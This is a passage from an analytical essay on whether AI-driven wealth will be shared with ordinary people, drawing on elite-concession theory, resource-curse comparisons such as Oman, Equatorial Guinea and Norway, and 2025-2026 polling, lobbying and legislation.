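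*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) argues that elites are unlikely to block development if they face strong political competition or are so entrenched that nothing threatens them. Elites between these extremes are more likely to block it. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest, in an explanation they call speculative, that landowners in Britain and Germany let industry grow because they expected to remain powerful, while those in Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted it because they had more to lose. Russia changed course after defeat in the Crimean War showed how dangerous it was to fall behind.

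Governments that fear falling behind a rival in AI are therefore unlikely to block the technology, but they and the companies they host may still block arrangements that would weaken their control over it. A company might accept a tax on its profits but fight a rule that let outsiders veto what it builds. Those who hold the gains would then promise money but keep control, and the poor in the first model had reason to doubt that kind of promise.

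### When nobody needs workers or soldiers

Past elites made concessions to people they needed, such as workers who could strike and soldiers who could refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917, troops sent to put down the protests joined them, and the Tsar abdicated within days. AI that could do most jobs would make strikes much less effective, and machines that could police a city would not join protesters out of sympathy.

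In the example above, a revolution was certain to succeed. Suppose instead that it might fail, leaving each poor person with 5 a year. Revolt is then worth more than the usual 10 only if its chance of success is above 62.5%. If surveillance and drones lowered the chance below that, the elite would no longer need to offer the poor anything, however unequal the country became.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry beyond governments, arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any hostile AI seizing control. Companies and governments have served human needs partly because they relied on people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, they will have less reason to respond to people, even if nobody intends to harm them. People who have lost economic influence will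 also find it harder to defend their political influence.

According to the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), such scenarios all assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stalled while companies still needed many human workers, those workers would keep much of their bargaining power. Their power probably also depends on which jobs remain. A few thousand technicians who could shut down a country's data centres would have great leverage, but they might use it only for themselves.

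### What happens in countries that live on oil and minerals

Some governments already get much of their income from sources that need few workers, such as oil. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses these governments as a model for an economy run by AI. It argues that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because those people either produce income for them or can threaten their hold on power. A government funded by taxes on its citizens has reason to build schools, since educated people earn more and pay more tax. Relying on oil revenue weakens that reason, and relying on AI revenue would weaken it further.

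The Democratic Republic of the Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This contrast proves little by itself, because the country has also suffered decades of war and dictatorship. Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison, because each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in charge from the 1970s.

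In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept most of the oil money. *The Intelligence Curse* draws on the work of the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain the difference by the threats that rulers faced. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the south and spent heavily on public services.

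Oman therefore supports the theory of concession under threat. It also shows that a ruler with little economic need for his people may still look after them well. Drago and Laine doubt that people could rely on this in an AI economy. A ruler who made concessions under threat could later return to repression, and AI would help him find and defeat opponents before they became dangerous.

Norway is the most important counterexample. It has one of the highest standards of living in the world and saves its oil income in a fund for the whole country. But it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. OECD's *To benefit from plenty* adds the example of Chile, which used its copper wealth well and has a very different history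 from Norway's.

Norwegian voters controlled the state before the oil money arrived, and voters in many of today's AI powers are in a similar position. The United States is a democracy with working courts, although China is not. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's income. The government still depends on its citizens for much of the rest, and companies still need them as workers. Norway is therefore evidence that a democracy can share a large windfall, but not that democracy would survive if the state no longer needed its people for anything.

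Economists also blame resource booms for crowding out manufacturing. In *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, Frankel (2026) finds that past experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support this claim. His finding has little bearing on Drago and Laine's argument, because theirs is about what rulers want rather than which industries survive.

### Would a larger total be enough?

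Sharing costs less as the total grows (see the earlier argument from abundance), and it might also become more necessary. Suppose AI makes the economy in the first example 100 times larger, but the poor still earn 10 each. A successful revolution would now give each of them 1,300 a year, so if they valued every unit equally, they would revolt even with a 0.4% chance of success. With logarithmic utility, they would need a chance of about 12%.

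The elite could buy off the poor cheaply. If a revolt had a 1% chance of success and the poor valued every unit of income equally, the elite would need to pay each poor person about 8 units a year, or 0.3% of the economy. An elite worried about revolt might gladly pay that. But repression may also become cheaper, and the payments would stop if the chance of a successful revolt fell close to zero. Even while the payments lasted, the poor would be better off than before but would have only 18 units a year, in a country where the average was 2,000, and would depend almost entirely on the elite.

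Abundance also makes values more important. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women won the vote mostly because attitudes had changed, even though some suffragettes used bombs. They suggest values could be decisive because women's votes had no major consequences for redistribution between rich and poor. Moral arguments for sharing the gains from AI may likewise succeed more easily if abundance means the powerful have to give up less.

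### Competition between the powerful

A divided elite often seeks allies among ordinary people. British parties competed over how to extend the vote, and governments fighting large wars needed citizens willing to serve. Rival AI companies might also seek public support against each other, and rival states might court poorer countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare AI benefit-sharing between states to foreign aid, which great powers have long used to win influence.

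Competition among those who hold the gains leads them to share only while ordinary people have something the rivals want. Politicians in a democracy would still need votes, but popular support would matter much less to a general with an army of machines. Competition can even discourage sharing. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind a state that let them reinvest everything.

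How far a state fell behind its rival would depend on the size of the tax. If a company reinvested all its profits and grew by 50% a year, a tax on a tenth of those profits would cut its growth to 45%. After ten years, it would be about 29% smaller than an untaxed rival. A government might accept that gap in peacetime but not in a race it thought would decide who controlled the future. If both states adopted the tax, neither would fall behind, so the case for an agreement between them also supports redistribution at home.

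### How well existing rights would hold

People don't have to win every right again in each generation. A retired person produces little that a government can tax, yet rich democracies spend more on pensions than on almost anything else, partly because pensioners vote. Democracy also creates parties, unions and newspapers that defend it. All 27 countries that one widely used dataset counts as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020.

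But that figure doesn't show what happened in between. Germany was one of the 27, and Hitler destroyed its democracy in 1933. Formal rights can also survive while losing much of their value. Economists call a country a *captured democracy* if a small elite controls its economic policy despite free elections. After the American Civil War, the Southern states had to end slavery and let black men vote. Landowners responded with violence, restrictions on where workers could go, and rules that took the vote away again. The plantation economy survived well into the twentieth century.

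Southern landowners resisted because they still depended on cheap labour. An AI company would not need to hold on to workers, so it would have less reason to repress people or bargain with them. It could spend its money on elections and lobbying instead. Existing rights would probably slow people's loss of influence a great deal, but those rights need defenders with resources of their own.

### Polls, lobbying and laws in 2025 and 2026

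Many voters worry about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

Worry does not necessarily lead people to support payments. When Gallup and Northeastern University asked Americans in 2018 about a basic income for workers displaced by AI, 48% were in favour. Among those supporters, 80% thought companies should pay higher taxes to fund it, but fewer than half were willing to pay higher taxes themselves. Whether a majority supports compensation may therefore depend on who pays. Attitudes could change quickly if many people lost their jobs.

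The industry has organised to influence lawmakers. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over separate state laws. Meta set up its own political groups. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports stronger safeguards. The powerful are divided, as the theory of elite competition would predict, but they have mostly fought over regulation rather than who should receive the profits.

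The side with more money has not always won political fights over AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although parts of the industry supported the ban. In September, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects employees who report dangers. The law also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, a small step towards sharing access. But in December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

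American tax policy moved away from sharing the gains from AI. The budget law of July 2025 let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, which lowers the tax on building data centres.

Some companies have offered shares before any law required them to. They may be acting out of generosity, or trying to head off something harsher, such as Senator Sanders's plan to take half of the industry. According to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, companies would make such offers while public anger is a real threat, and many of the offers would fade if the anger did.

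### Settling terms while people still have leverage

Workers facing AI resemble Fearon's declining state, which does best to act before its rival grows stronger. They can strike and vote now, but may later have only the vote. American dockworkers had leverage in October 2024 because employers needed them to unload ships. After a three-day strike closed ports on the East and Gulf coasts, they won a 62% pay rise over six years, and the final contract limited automation. That contract expires in 2030, and the union's position may be weaker by then.

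The dockworkers' deal also has a drawback, because it protects one group by limiting a technology that could lower costs for everybody else. Workers in general would gain more from letting AI raise output and securing a claim on the proceeds, but no single union can negotiate that for the whole country. That would take a government, and governments respond when voters agree on what they want.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, the post that the later essays built on, Drago expected the outcome to become fixed within one to five years after machines could outperform people at most work. This is a guess, but many democracies take longer than that to pass and carry out a major tax reform. If he is even roughly right, negotiations that begin only after mass unemployment would come too late.

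The form of the agreement matters as much as its date. A parliament can cancel a yearly payment in its next budget. If the chance of cancellation were 5% each year, the payment would have a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. If repeal required a constitutional amendment and the yearly chance were 1%, the payment would have an 82% chance of lasting that long. Giving people shares in companies would create owners with a reason to defend them, although shares are worth little when insiders control the company, as Russia's voucher privatization showed. Votes, independent courts and human control of the police and army would protect all the other terms, so giving up these protections for a larger payment makes little sense.

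Settling every term now carries risks, because nobody knows how large the gains will be, and a heavy tax on an industry that still needs investment could reduce them. A compulsory version of the Windfall Clause's sliding scale would avoid most of this problem, because companies would owe little unless their profits became enormous. If that happened, workers would benefit from having made the deal while others still needed their consent.

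People outside the leading countries have less bargaining power. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect governments to deal with inequality at home before inequality abroad, because they have stronger reasons to. A farmer in Ethiopia can't vote in American elections or strike against an American company. Her government can offer or withhold access to its market, its minerals or its support in a dispute between great powers, and would do better to bargain jointly with its neighbours. Its leverage, too, will last only as long as the leading powers need what it offers.
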